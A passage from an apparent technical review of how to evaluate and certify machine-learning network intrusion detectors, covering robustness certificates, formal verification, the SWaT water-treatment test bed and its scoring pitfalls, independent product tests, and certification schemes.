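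Even so, the guarantee fits real attacks poorly, because it holds only if all the other features stay exactly the same. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Li treats the number of outgoing packets as controllable and the average gap between all packets in the flow as not directly controllable. An attacker who adds packets will normally change both, and any change to the average gap, however small, puts the flow outside the guaranteed region. Pierazzi and colleagues described such side effects, and a guarantee has to include them to cover real traffic.

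The computation required rules out live use for now. Each flow needs 200 runs of a model with 8 billion parameters, so the company with 10 million flows a day would need 2 billion runs a day. Two conventional tree-based models, XGBoost and LightGBM, reached certified accuracies of 37–80% at the smaller radius without any noise training. Unlike those models, a language model can accept flows with unfamiliar features, but when Li trained LLaMA3 on one dataset and tested it on another with three shared classes, it was right a third of the time, no better than guessing.

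### Checking a guarantee against attacks

Li compared the guarantees with actual attacks by altering flows to fool an XGBoost model and then giving them to the smoothed language models. At most 8.6% of these attacks succeeded, while 59–82% of flows had certificates at radii numerically equal to the attack budgets. The results are consistent with the guarantees, since the detectors withstood at least the certified share of attacks.

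Li rightly calls this a consistency check, not a proof. The attacks were weak because they targeted a different model. The attack success rates also left out flows that the detector had misclassified before any attack, while the certified share counted them as failures. The budgets are also measured differently, since an attack that changes each of 14 features by up to 0.05 can have a length of up to 0.19, well beyond a radius of 0.05.

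An assessor could run a more demanding check by searching for an evasion inside each certified flow's own radius, with full access to the model and the same vote that the product uses. The search should never succeed, except because of the small error probability in the bound or the randomness of the vote. A clear success would reveal a mistake in the software or the theorem, such as the product applying noise differently from the laboratory. A failed search would add little evidence, since the proof already rules out success if everything is correct.

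### Proving rules about traffic

Formal verification can prove how a detector behaves on whole categories of traffic, not just on inputs close to recorded flows. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for what a detector must do with certain kinds of flow and used a solver to check that a neural network obeyed them.

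Their network reads the sizes, directions, flags and time gaps of the first ten packets, along with the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two machines. One rule, GoodHTTP, requires the answer "benign" for every flow that meets these conditions:

- The first three packets open a TCP connection in the normal way, with the expected sizes and flags.
- The fourth packet is a web request of ordinary size, and the server acknowledges it.
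- Enough time has passed since the last flow between the two machines.
- The later packets have normal sizes and gaps.

The solver, Marabou, looks for a flow that meets all the conditions but gets the wrong answer. It can do this because each unit in the network outputs either zero or its input. Once Marabou fixes which of the two applies to each unit, the network reduces to a set of linear inequalities, which Marabou can solve exactly. If it rules out every combination, it has proved the rule; otherwise, it produces a counterexample, a flow that breaks the rule.

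A person then inspects the counterexample. If the flow could not exist, perhaps because it has a negative duration, the rule needs another condition. Some rules went through more than 40 such revisions. If the flow is plausible, the network needs retraining. During training, a gradient attack searches the region described by each rule for flows that the network misclassifies, and the team adds them to the training set with the label the rule prescribes. Even for simple port scans, the solver could not prove any rule about the network until the team had trained it this way.

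A proof that a detector follows a rule is useful only if the rule is correct. Equation 17 in the paper describes a flood of web requests that follow each other too quickly, but it gives the required answer as "benign". The surrounding text implies "malicious", so this is almost certainly a misprint. If the rule given to the solver contained the same error, the proof would guarantee that the detector labels the attack benign. The printed rule for malformed connections classifies any flow without a proper web request as malicious, including every ordinary name lookup, so it makes sense only for a detector that receives only web traffic. An assessor should check the rules in the code as carefully as the proof.

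### Generalisation to other networks

Flood and colleagues trained the networks on denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and on new attacks that they produced with DetGen, a traffic generator. (The paper labels the scores as both F1 and accuracy.)

| Model | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | DetGen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.56 |
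| Small network, trained on the rules | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The test sets were half benign and half malicious, so the first two models did little better than guessing. The network trained on the rules also did well on password guessing, which was not in its training data, scoring 0.89 on both SSH attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and FTP attacks from DetGen.

For comparison, the team trained another network to resist small changes to each recorded flow and proved mathematically that it did. Even with this guarantee, the network scored only 0.58 on the other dataset. This result agrees with Zaro's finding that resistance to small changes is a poor guide to performance on new attacks.

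The rules probably helped because they contain knowledge that the training data lacked. Experts know that floods and password guessing both involve many connections in quick succession, and the rules forced the network to use that fact. It is less clear how well such rules would work for attacks without an obvious pattern. An attacker could also spread the connections over many machines, so each pair of addresses connects only occasionally. Conversely, an office whose staff share one public address might produce harmless flows in quick succession.

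The proofs also covered few benign flows. Across the training and test sets, between 0.12% (123 of 102,624) and 10.88% of benign flows met the conditions of a benign rule. A proof that the detector never flags such flows therefore barely helps to estimate its false-positive rate. The full set of attack rules covered at least 99.9% of malicious flows, but those the team proved covered only 41–83%. Flood and colleagues consider the low benign coverage encouraging because the rules deliberately target only some kinds of benign traffic. That is reasonable for a training method, but a certificate would have to state the coverage.

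### The cost of a proof

Proving the GoodHTTP rule took 41 seconds for a network with about 44,000 parameters and 19,708 seconds (about five and a half hours) for one with 2.8 million. The larger network had 65 times as many parameters and took 480 times as long. Proving all the rules for the small network took about eight minutes.

Complicated rules can lengthen a proof more than large networks do. If each of ten packets may travel in either direction, the solver has to check 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Flood and colleagues cut this to 16 checks by allowing only four common patterns, which covered about 60% of the malicious training flows. A laboratory could run a five-hour proof for each product version, but a proof covering every pattern of traffic might never finish.

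The solver is also useful when it finds counterexamples. The team took a separate network that detects SQL injection and let the solver delay packets, pad them or switch on extra flags. Delays were by far the most effective, padding worked only with much larger changes, and flags alone never worked. The search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop. The strong effect of delays fits the sensitivity to timing that Huang and colleagues measured by smoothing, but nobody replayed the altered flows as real attacks.

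Flood and colleagues also tried *BARS* on a network that had passed the solver's checks. The learned noise pushed most features below their valid range of 0 to 1, and the network's output didn't change once the values were clipped to that range. *BARS* therefore reported radii well above 1, which is more than the entire range of a feature. An assessor who converted such a radius into packets would notice at once that something was wrong. Flood and colleagues accept that *BARS* works as intended in more general settings.

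### Tree ensembles

Random forests and boosted trees are among the most common models for flow data, and they suit exact proofs. A single tree is easy to verify because the solver only has to follow every branch that the permitted changes can reach and check whether any ends in the wrong answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that the time needed is proportional to the size of the tree.

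An ensemble is harder to check than a single tree because its trees vote together. Each end point of a tree corresponds to a box of feature values, such as "fewer than 30 packets and longer than 5 seconds". An attacker can reach a combination of end points only if their boxes overlap. The solver has to choose one box from each tree so that the boxes overlap and give the lowest attack score. With 50 trees and ten reachable end points in each, there are 10⁵⁰ combinations before excluding those that don't overlap. No known method is fast in every case, but Chen and colleagues found good lower bounds hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method, including for ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

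The share of inputs on which a model can be proved stable varies widely. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) reports a random forest for predicting vehicle collisions that was right on 90.4% of samples. The solver proved it stable on only 48.9% when each feature could change by 5% of its range. Verification took 56 seconds for 20 trees. Deeper trees were more accurate but less stable. Zaro's proofs for a random forest on network traffic covered nearly every sampled attack flow, but the attacker could alter only some of the features. Such percentages are of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which features the attacker may change and by how much.

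In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani applied a verifier called VoTE to detectors for ordinary networks, smart devices and cars. VoTE calculates which answers are possible anywhere in a box of inputs. If only the correct answer is possible, the box passes. If the correct answer is impossible, the whole box is a region of counterexamples. Otherwise, VoTE splits the box and checks each part. Mapping the counterexample regions took 33 to 155 minutes for ensembles of 25 or 50 trees.

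They then used the map to raise an alert when a new flow fell in or near a region of counterexamples, and correctly classified at least 98% of a mixture of altered and unaltered samples. This method detects altered flows but doesn't provide a guarantee, because it assumes they will land near those regions. The budgets were also tiny, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each feature's range. For a feature that runs from 0 to 10,000 packets, the smallest budget is a single packet. They also observed that training tree ensembles on altered flows, a common defence for neural networks, made the ensembles easier to fool.

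A vendor can also design the model so that a proof is easy. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara and Prezza, 2023) presents a way to train a restricted type of ensemble that a computer can verify in seconds. The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered data, but the ensembles are more robust than ordinary ones. This may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a product that needs a new assessment after every retraining.

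### What a guarantee leaves out

A detector's answer can be guaranteed and still be wrong. If a dataset mislabels a port scan as benign, a proof that the detector will keep classifying it as benign counts as a success. Some of the *BARS* results have a related problem. *BARS* reports an average radius of 0.15 for the FTP password-guessing class in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but that attack targeted a closed port and never reached a login prompt.

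A guarantee also does not cover attacks unlike those it was calculated for, which is why Zaro's random forest could have near-perfect guarantees for known attacks and still miss many unseen port scans.

The proof also starts from the features, which another program computes after grouping packets into flows. If that program ends every flow after ten seconds and an attacker's connection lasts 9.99 seconds, a delay of 20 milliseconds pushes the last packets into a new flow and changes the packet counts, duration and totals of the first. This small change to the traffic may move the features far outside the region the proof covers. A mistake in the program, such as CICFlowMeter's early closing of flows, can have the same effect without any attacker.

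Finally, an attacker doesn't have to stay inside the region the proof covers. The region's limits should therefore be based on what an attacker could plausibly do, not on the largest region for which the vendor managed to prove a guarantee.

Within those limits, an exact proof has an advantage over an adversarial test because the result doesn't depend on the tester's skill. Two laboratories with the same model, flows and limits should reach the same verdict whenever their solvers finish. A certificate could state, for example, that for 990 of 1,000 sampled password-guessing flows, version 4.2 at its shipped threshold would still raise an alert under any combination of up to 20 extra outgoing packets and up to 200 milliseconds of added delay per packet. To support that claim, the proof would have to cover every feature those changes affect.

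## Test beds and independent product tests

A proof covers a model, but the product a buyer installs also has to capture packets, group them into flows and keep up with network traffic. Testers can examine the whole product on a test bed, which is a controlled network or industrial installation where they run attacks and normal activity.

### What a test bed adds to a recording

On a test bed, the testers launch the attacks themselves, so they know when each one began and what it was meant to do. They can also repeat each attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that no one can collect exactly the same network traffic twice, even in an identical environment, so repeated runs show how much a result varies by chance.

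A test bed also shows how the product handles load. A sensor that can't keep up drops packets. If it lost one packet in ten, it would record only about 22 of the 24 outgoing packets in the SSH password-guessing connection, and the gaps between them would look longer. A test on ready-made flows can't reveal this problem.

The greatest advantage is that testers can change one condition while holding the others fixed. DetGen, the traffic generator that Flood and colleagues used to test their rule-trained detectors, is built for this. They capped the attacker's bandwidth at 10, 25 or 50 megabits a second. In five scenarios, they also varied either the size of the web page or database under attack or the amount of padding.

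Bandwidth matters because it changes the timing features. For example, the server's 11,600-byte response to the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 takes 9 milliseconds to send at 10 megabits a second and 2 milliseconds at 50. If a detector caught the attacks at one speed and missed them at the other, the tester would know that the change in timing was the cause.

Flood and colleagues give a single score for each attack type on DetGen traffic, so readers can't see whether a detector did worse at 10 megabits than at 50. The benign traffic in the test came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so a model could in principle score well by telling the two networks apart. An assessor should generate both benign and attack traffic on the same test bed and report results for each condition separately.

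### The SWaT water-treatment plant

Industrial test beds add a physical process. One of the most widely used is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that filters about 19 litres of water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe its six stages:

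1. A tank takes in raw water.
2. Sensors check the water's quality, and pumps add chemicals if necessary.
3. Fine membranes filter the water.
4. Ultraviolet lamps destroy the remaining chlorine.
5. Reverse osmosis removes inorganic impurities.
6. A tank stores the clean water.

A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, runs each stage. One network connects the controllers to their sensors, pumps and valves, and another connects them to the operators' workstation. A database called the historian stores 51 sensor readings and device states every second.

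In December 2015 the team ran the plant for 11 days and attacked it during the last four. They intercepted packets on the second network and replaced sensor readings with false ones. In one attack they shut off the pump that draws water from the first tank and held the tank's reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to make it overflow. In another they reported too high a level in the third stage's tank. The controller then pumped water out, which would eventually have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

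The SWaT recording includes network traffic, but researchers rarely use it, according to *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection. Most train an anomaly detector on the historian's data, so that it learns, for example, how the water level changes while a pump runs. A good SWaT score is therefore evidence that a detector can recognize an attack's physical effects, but it is almost no evidence about a product that inspects packets.

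In one of the clearer results, *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) reports finding 29 attacks, compared with 25 in earlier work by Kaspersky. If the total is 36, the detection rate is 81%, with a lower bound of about 67% even if the attacks are treated as independent samples.

The attackers never repeated an attack, so Lamberts and colleagues consider the data nearly useless for measuring how well a detector recognises any particular type. An assessor with access to the SWaT plant could overcome this limit by repeating attacks, for example by running the overflow attack 30 times from different water levels. Later public recordings have added little. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page from iTrust, the centre that runs the plant, lists six further attacks in July 2019 and a series of malware infections that December,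 while the recordings from 2017, 2020 and 2023 contain no attacks.

Researchers therefore still rely on the 2015 SWaT data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes SWaT as a widely used benchmark, and *PhaseNet++* (2026) trains and tests a new detector on it.

### Disputes over the SWaT labels

Goh and colleagues had logged the start and end of every attack, so they called the labelling straightforward. The log records the attackers' actions, which do not always show when the plant began to misbehave or whether it did.

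Sources disagree even on the number of attacks. Goh and colleagues give 36, while iTrust's page gives 41. The difference is probably the five attacks that the 2019 neural-network study lists as having no physical impact. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) reports 18 attacks with no observable influence on the process. A detector that uses only process data shouldn't be marked down for missing an attack that left no trace in that data.

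The end of an attack causes more trouble. After the 12-minute overflow attack, the water level took nearly two hours to settle. If a detector keeps its alarm on for 100 minutes after the attackers stop, it is correctly reporting a disturbed plant, but those 6,000 seconds are labelled normal and count as false positives. They alone would add about 1.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

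Researchers handle this in incompatible ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) excludes the 600 seconds after each attack from the attack-free data used to set its thresholds. It also excludes the 100 seconds before each attack, because some effects appear before the labelled start. Ten minutes is far too short for the overflow attack. The neural-network study instead counts an alert up to 15 minutes after an attack as a detection. Depending on the method, the same alert can be counted as a false alarm, counted as a detection or ignored.

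The labels also contain ordinary mistakes. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that the labelled times of one attack match no event in the official list. Inoue's *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning Errata* reports that 37 of 449,919 labels read "A ttack", with a stray space. The team's scripts had treated some of these as normal, which slightly changed its published results.

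A test bed can avoid most of these problems if its operators separately log when the attackers act and when the process is disturbed. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) similarly argues for labelling whole events with a documented start and end, which would also let testers measure how quickly a detector responds.

### Credit for a whole attack

Many SWaT papers use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the rule counts every second of that attack as detected. The reasoning is sensible, since one alert may be enough for an operator to act. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

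The rule also gives high scores to random alarms. Suppose a program flags one second in 200 at random. During a 12-minute attack, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of the 720 seconds, and point adjustment then counts all 720 as detected. About 12% of the 449,919 seconds in the attack recording are labeled as attacks, so the program also raises about 2,000 false alarms over the whole recording, or 16 an hour. Its F1 would still be about 0.97, because point adjustment would credit it with detecting more than 50,000 seconds of attack. Without the adjustment, its F1 would be about 0.01.

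Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed the effect by scoring several methods on SWaT both ways:

| Method | F1 with adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (neural network) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN (neural network) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| Alarm when a sensor leaves its normal range | 0.234 | 0.231 |

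Random guessing beats every other method when the adjustment is used. Without it, guessing scores about the same as an alarm that never stops, and the best method is principal component analysis, a simple linear technique that outperforms both neural networks. All these figures are somewhat inflated because Sarfraz and colleagues chose each threshold on the test data, as the papers they were checking had done. *PhaseNet++* avoids both problems by setting its threshold on separate validation data and making no adjustment.

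Dropping the adjustment doesn't make the score fair. One SWaT attack lasted more than nine hours and accounts for 63% of all attack seconds, so a detector that missed it but caught every other attack in full would have a detection rate of only 37%. When Lamberts and colleagues re-scored five published detectors, one neural network scored far below the others for this reason, although it had found most of the attacks. Accuracy is no better, since a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%.

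Counting each attack once solves both problems. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) defends crediting a whole event but ignores the event's length, so the nine-hour attack counts as much as a two-minute one. For cases where one warning is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score that counts detections by attack and false alarms by second. A test can also give credit only for an alarm soon after the attack starts.

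Some newer metrics have flaws of their own. Lamberts and colleagues found that random alarms scored better than two of the five real detectors under a metric called affiliation. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested replacements for point adjustment on six other benchmarks. In a single run, random scores rarely came close to those of the best real detector. But if someone reported the best of three random attempts, it could come that close under affiliation on a quarter of the data series. Metrics based on precision and recall were much less vulnerable. Vendors therefore still need to be limited to one attempt, whichever metric is chosen.

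Sarfraz and colleagues want researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark because they consider it flawed and unreliable. They support this mainly with a personal communication from another researcher, but the disputes over labels and scoring are reason enough not to put a SWaT F1 score by itself in a certificate. The plant itself is still valuable because an assessor could use it to report how many attacks a product detected, how long each detection took and how many false alarms it raised per day.

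### What independent product tests measure

Commercial products undergo different tests, mostly of firewalls, intrusion prevention systems or software on individual computers. None of these tests measures a product's machine-learning component separately.

RFC 9411, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in March 2023, describes how to measure a product's performance under load. The tester switches on the product's security functions, sends web traffic through it and measures throughput, delay and the number of connections it can handle. At most one transaction in 100,000 may fail. This limit would expose frequent false alarms in a product that blocks traffic, at least on the simple traffic in the test, but not in a passive IDS, because its alarms don't make transactions fail. An appendix adds a test with exploits for known vulnerabilities.

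NetSecOPEN, an industry group whose members include vendors, laboratories and makers of test equipment, certifies products using this method. It publishes the reports, but it certifies products one at a time rather than putting all vendors through the same test each year. Vendors help fund the group through their membership. Its exploit tests have used both a public list of exploits and a private one that vendors can't see, which is a simple way to detect tuning. If a product blocks 99% of the public list and 80% of the private one, the 80% is the more reliable figure for a buyer.

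CyberRatings, an American non-profit organisation, mainly tests whether products block exploits, including those disguised by evasion techniques such as splitting or encoding traffic. It also checks whether they block harmless traffic. Its comparison of cloud firewalls appeared in April 2025. Evasion deserves its heavy weight in such tests because one successful technique can hide many different exploits. But these techniques mostly target the code that reassembles and decodes traffic, so a product could resist every disguise in the test and still miss an attacker who fools a learned model by changing the timing of packets.

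MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, evaluates security products by imitating the attacks of real groups. For each step of an attack, MITRE records whether the product detected it and how much information the analyst received, from a log of the relevant activity to the name of the technique. Vendors pay to take part. MITRE publishes the results free of charge and does not rank the products. In the round published in December 2025, testers imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group.

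These evaluations mainly cover software on individual computers, but MITRE ran one for industrial products in 2021. It imitated Triton, malware that had attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, and five vendors took part. This evaluation is more relevant to a buyer of an industrial IDS than any firewall test, though it covered one attack and is now five years old.

If a product detects 72 of the 80 steps in an intrusion, the resulting 90% describes only that intrusion, but it can easily be misread as a detection rate. Because the steps depend on one another, the test counts as a sample of one in the earlier sample-size calculation. The percentage also gives every step equal weight, although missing the first few may matter more than missing the last few.

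### Objections and the testers' replies

Background traffic on a test bed is artificial. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that test beds tend to oversimplify networks, and that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets are ineffective or assume unrealistic settings. Testers rightly argue that a fair comparison needs the same traffic for every product, which no live network can supply. But a false-positive rate measured on generated web requests doesn't carry over to a hospital network with scanners, old printers and backup jobs. The test can only show which product raises more false alarms on the test traffic.

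Every test uses a short list of attacks. Goh and colleagues accept that the number of possible attacks on SWaT is infinite, and say they chose theirs systematically, by the number of stages and devices under attack. MITRE defends its choice as realistic because its testers reproduce the methods of known groups from reports of real incidents. Neither way of choosing makes a few attacks a representative sample, so it is better to treat each attack as a named case and publish its result separately.

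MITRE names the attacker groups in advance, so a vendor can study their known techniques and write rules for them before the test. MITRE wants products to improve as a result, and it marks detections that appeared only after a vendor changed its configuration. This preparation helps customers who face those groups, but it makes the results weaker evidence of how a product would handle other attackers. Vendors can also skip the test, as Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did in 2025 after taking part in earlier years. They cited other priorities.

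The last objection is that the people using the product in MITRE's product evaluations are the vendor's own specialists, who know that an attack is coming and where to look. MITRE began counting false alarms on harmless activity in 2024, which helps, but nobody has to find the attack among a month of ordinary alerts. MITRE has also evaluated managed security services. In those tests, the vendor's analysts investigate without knowing in advance which group the testers will imitate. This is much closer to real work, but it still doesn't test the buyer's analysts.

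### Shadow operation on the buyer's network

A buyer can avoid artificial traffic by running the detector in shadow operation. The detector receives a copy of the live traffic and records its alerts, but it blocks nothing and the security team doesn't depend on it. If it normally blocks attacks, it records what it would have blocked.

A trial on the buyer's own network is the best way to measure false alarms and load for that buyer, because no outside laboratory can supply these figures. Suppose a hospital keeps the product's version and threshold fixed, runs it for 30 days and investigates every case the product reports. If 12 cases are false, the average is 0.4 false alarms a day, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.65 a day if the cases are independent. The hospital can also count dropped packets during the busiest hour and record how long each investigation took.

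A month may miss important activity, such as an annual software upgrade or a week of maintenance. The buyer should choose a period that includes such activity and record what happened during that period. If the vendor adjusts the product partway through, the count should start again.

Shadow operation alone can't measure the detection rate, because nobody knows how many attacks took place. A month without alerts may mean that there were no attacks or that the detector missed them all. Comparing the detector's alerts with those of the existing IDS helps a little, but it doesn't reveal attacks that both products missed.

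The buyer has to plant attacks to learn anything about detection. An authorised team could guess passwords on a test server, scan part of the network and copy out dummy files, at times the analysts don't know. If the detector caught 18 of 20 independent planted attacks, the lower bound on its detection rate for attacks like these would be about 72%. Even this small test would show whether the product works with the buyer's network layout and whether the analysts notice its alerts.

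Attacking a working plant is dangerous, so a city's waterworks can't let a test team overflow a tank. It could instead add recorded attack packets to the copy of the traffic that the detector receives, so that the packets never reach the controllers. But the sensors would still report a normal process, so a detector that compares commands with their physical effects would find a mismatch that a real attack might not produce. Physical attacks should therefore be run on a test bed like SWaT, and false alarms are best measured at the real plant.

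PETRAS, a British research centre for the security of connected devices, has deployment guidelines for industry that fit this approach, although they don't mention shadow operation. Its *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* advises operators to identify their critical equipment first and capture data at suitable points around it. It also advises them to use performance measures that account for false alarms, which distract staff, and to prefer tools that show where, when and why something looked abnormal. After installation, it recommends reassessing the detector regularly and, if feasible, collecting fresh data from the site.

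PETRAS's suggestion that detectors needing few or no labelled attacks should be the first choice, on the grounds that they can detect zero-day attacks, is more debatable. On office-style traffic, Zaro's two anomaly detectors caught far fewer attacks than a random forest caught from families it had never seen. Industrial processes are more repetitive, so anomaly detection may well work better there, but an operator shouldn't assume it. Planting attacks that the vendor has not seen would test the claim.

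## Combining the evidence and keeping a certificate valid

After testing, an assessor might have a label audit, error counts from several networks, the results of an adversarial test, a proof, and the record of a month in shadow operation. A certification scheme has to combine these into a statement about one product, and that statement has to remain valid after the vendor's next update.

### Why schemes for fixed software fit badly

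Most certification schemes assume that developers specified how the software behaves. An assessor lists its components, exercises them from outside and compares the responses with the specification. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior*, give four reasons why this works poorly for learned models:

- A list of components doesn't define the target, because the behaviour also depends on the training data and the training process.
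- The definition of a property such as robustness has to include the test method.
- Tests from outside are not enough. The assessor also has to examine the training data, which in ordinary software would be like examining the developer's experience.
- Systems have layers. An IDS contains a sensor, a program that builds flows, a model and an alert console, and no general method exists for combining certificates for such parts.

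Anisetti and colleagues propose separate checks on the data, the training process and the finished model, as the same group did in *Rethinking Certification*. Their example is again a malware detector whose data passed and whose training process failed. This time the finished model passed, detecting 96% of altered malware, just above the required 95%. The model in *Rethinking Certification* had detected none. When results can range from 0% to 96%, a verdict is of little use without an exact description of how the altered samples were made.

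An authority could issue a separate certificate for each of the three assessments or merge the assessments under rules fixed in advance. The choice of rules matters a great deal.

### A scheme for malware detectors

*Certifying Accuracy, Privacy, and Robustness of ML-Based Malware Detection* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, is the closest worked precedent for an IDS. It sets out a certification scheme for malware detectors and applies it to three of them. MalConv reads a program's file byte by byte. A hybrid detector reads text in the file and records the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system). The team's own detector measures the whole computer's use of processor, memory, disk and network for 60 seconds, rather than examining individual programs.

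The scheme covers three properties:

- Accuracy: the detector's accuracy or its AUC must be at least 0.96 on held-out samples.
- Privacy: a detector gets one point for reading program files or computer-wide figures, two for reading data about individual processes, and one more if this requires administrator rights. The total may not exceed two.
- Robustness: the training data must include at least 0.01% altered malware, or at most 10% of altered malware may evade the finished model. If only someone in complete control of the computer could alter the model's inputs, an argument to that effect replaces the evasion test.

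| Check | MalConv | Hybrid detector | Team's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pass (AUC 0.998) | Pass (accuracy 0.969) | Pass (accuracy 0.998) |
| Privacy | Pass (1 point) | Fail (4 points) | Pass (1 point) |
| Robustness: training | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Robustness: model | Fail (87% evaded) | Fail (82% evaded) | Pass (by argument) |
| Robustness certificate | No | No | Yes |

(The paper's results table shows the two robustness verdicts for the team's own detector the other way round, which contradicts the text.)

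The one robustness certificate is hard to defend. Bena and colleagues attacked their own detector by changing its input numbers, and when each could change by up to 9% of its range, all 100 altered malware samples evaded detection. They awarded the certificate anyway, reasoning that an attacker would need complete control of the computer to make such changes and that the detector would catch the malware before it got that far. But this assumes that the detector catches malware that is trying to hide, which the certificate is supposed to establish. Malware can also change its own disk and processor use by working more slowly. Bena and colleagues consider this difficult to do well, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

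The merging rule is also too easy to satisfy, because a system needs to pass only one of the two robustness checks. MalConv was trained on about a million files, so its developers could have earned it a robustness certificate by adding around 100 altered files (0.01%) to the training data, even if 87% of altered malware still got past it.

The 10% limit applies regardless of sample size. The MalConv test used 60 altered files, so the scheme would have accepted six evasions. A test of 60 independent files shows with 95% confidence that the evasion rate is below 10% only if at most one file evades detection.

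The accuracy figure for the team's own detector also calls for caution. Bena and colleagues recorded about 10,000 program runs on an isolated Windows 7 machine, used a generative model to produce 100,000 artificial samples from them, and mixed the two, so about nine in ten test samples were probably artificial. The certificate gives the accuracy and AUC, but a buyer would also want to know about the artificial samples and the old operating system.

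The scheme is very useful because each certificate refers to the test and the evidence behind it. This lets readers find all these weaknesses, which they could not do from a seal of approval alone.

### What would change for network traffic

A detection rate and a false-positive rate at the threshold the vendor ships would have to replace the minimum accuracy, because accuracy means little when attacks are rare.

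The argument from complete control also fails, because a remote attacker writes the packets and can delay or pad them without controlling anything on the victim's side. The assessor would therefore have to run an evasion test on every network detector. This test would be harder to run than the one on MalConv, whose testers knew that the malware still worked because they changed part of the file header that the operating system ignores. A tester who alters a password-guessing campaign has to send the packets and check that the server still receives every password.

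The assessor should count separate attack campaigns instead of individual flows. They should also record which network the results came from, because a nightly transfer of 50 gigabytes may be normal on one network and suspicious on another, whereas a malicious file is malicious on any computer.

The privacy score would carry over with little change. A detector that reads only flow summaries would score better than one that reads packet contents or employees' login records.

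A network scheme should require a product to pass every check relevant to a claim, because a good training record can't make up for attacks it fails to detect.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a product meets a stated claim. It sets out the evidence, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the doubts that remain. Here is an invented one:

| Part | Entry |
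|---|---|
| Claim | On the three networks tested, version 4.2 raises an alert on at least 89% of SSH password-guessing campaigns like those in the test |
| Argument | The campaigns used different tools, speeds and targets, so they count as separate samples. The vendor had not seen them |
| Evidence | Alerts on 58 of 60 campaigns, with packet recordings and attack logs |
| Doubts | One team designed all 60 campaigns, and none lasted longer than a day |

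Writing down the doubts lets a reader estimate how much they matter. For example, if the 60 campaigns were so alike that they provided only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the bound would fall from 89% to about 80%.

Aviation regulators face a similar problem with learned components in aircraft. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, lists the evidence that such a component needs. It defines evidence as the products of development and testing together with verifiable statements of fact. By this definition, packet recordings become evidence only when someone adds a statement, such as "58 of 60 campaigns raised an alert", that others can check against the recordings.

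Their work centres on the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which a component is designed. They want every requirement to refer to at least one of these conditions, and every condition to appear in at least one requirement. For an IDS, this would quickly expose gaps. If the vendor lists "traffic up to 1 gigabit a second" as a condition but no requirement mentions speed, nobody has a reason to test the product under load.

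Agogino and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much evidence is enough. They also focus mainly on neural networks that don't change after training, so their advice applies most directly to a detector whose model stays fixed.

A more important difference is that an IDS has an opponent. Agogino and colleagues do consider inputs designed to fool a model, but their main reason for expecting the model to work in service is that the test data come from the same distribution as the real inputs. A runway doesn't change its appearance because a camera has recognised it, but attackers change their behaviour when they are detected. If a detector misses only the slowest 3% of password-guessing campaigns and attackers find out, most future campaigns may be slow.

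The same difference affects one of their safeguards, a monitor that detects inputs outside the design domain and switches to a simpler backup. An attacker could deliberately send an IDS strange traffic to make it switch to the backup, so the backup would need its own evasion test.

### A sample certificate

Suppose an assessor has tested version 4.2 of the hypothetical random-forest detector on three office networks, with 20 planted campaigns of each attack type on each network. The figures are invented, but the 95% confidence bounds are calculated from the counts.

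| Line | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.2, with digital fingerprints of the model file and the flow-building program | Fingerprints recalculated on a retail unit |
| Settings | Alert threshold 0.71; signatures switched off | Configuration file deposited before the test |
| Networks | Three wired office networks with 300 to 1,800 computers, up to 1 gigabit a second | Network descriptions; load test |
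| Dates | March to May 2026 | Recording logs |
| SSH password guessing | 58 of 60 campaigns detected (at least 89%) | Attack logs, packets and label audit |
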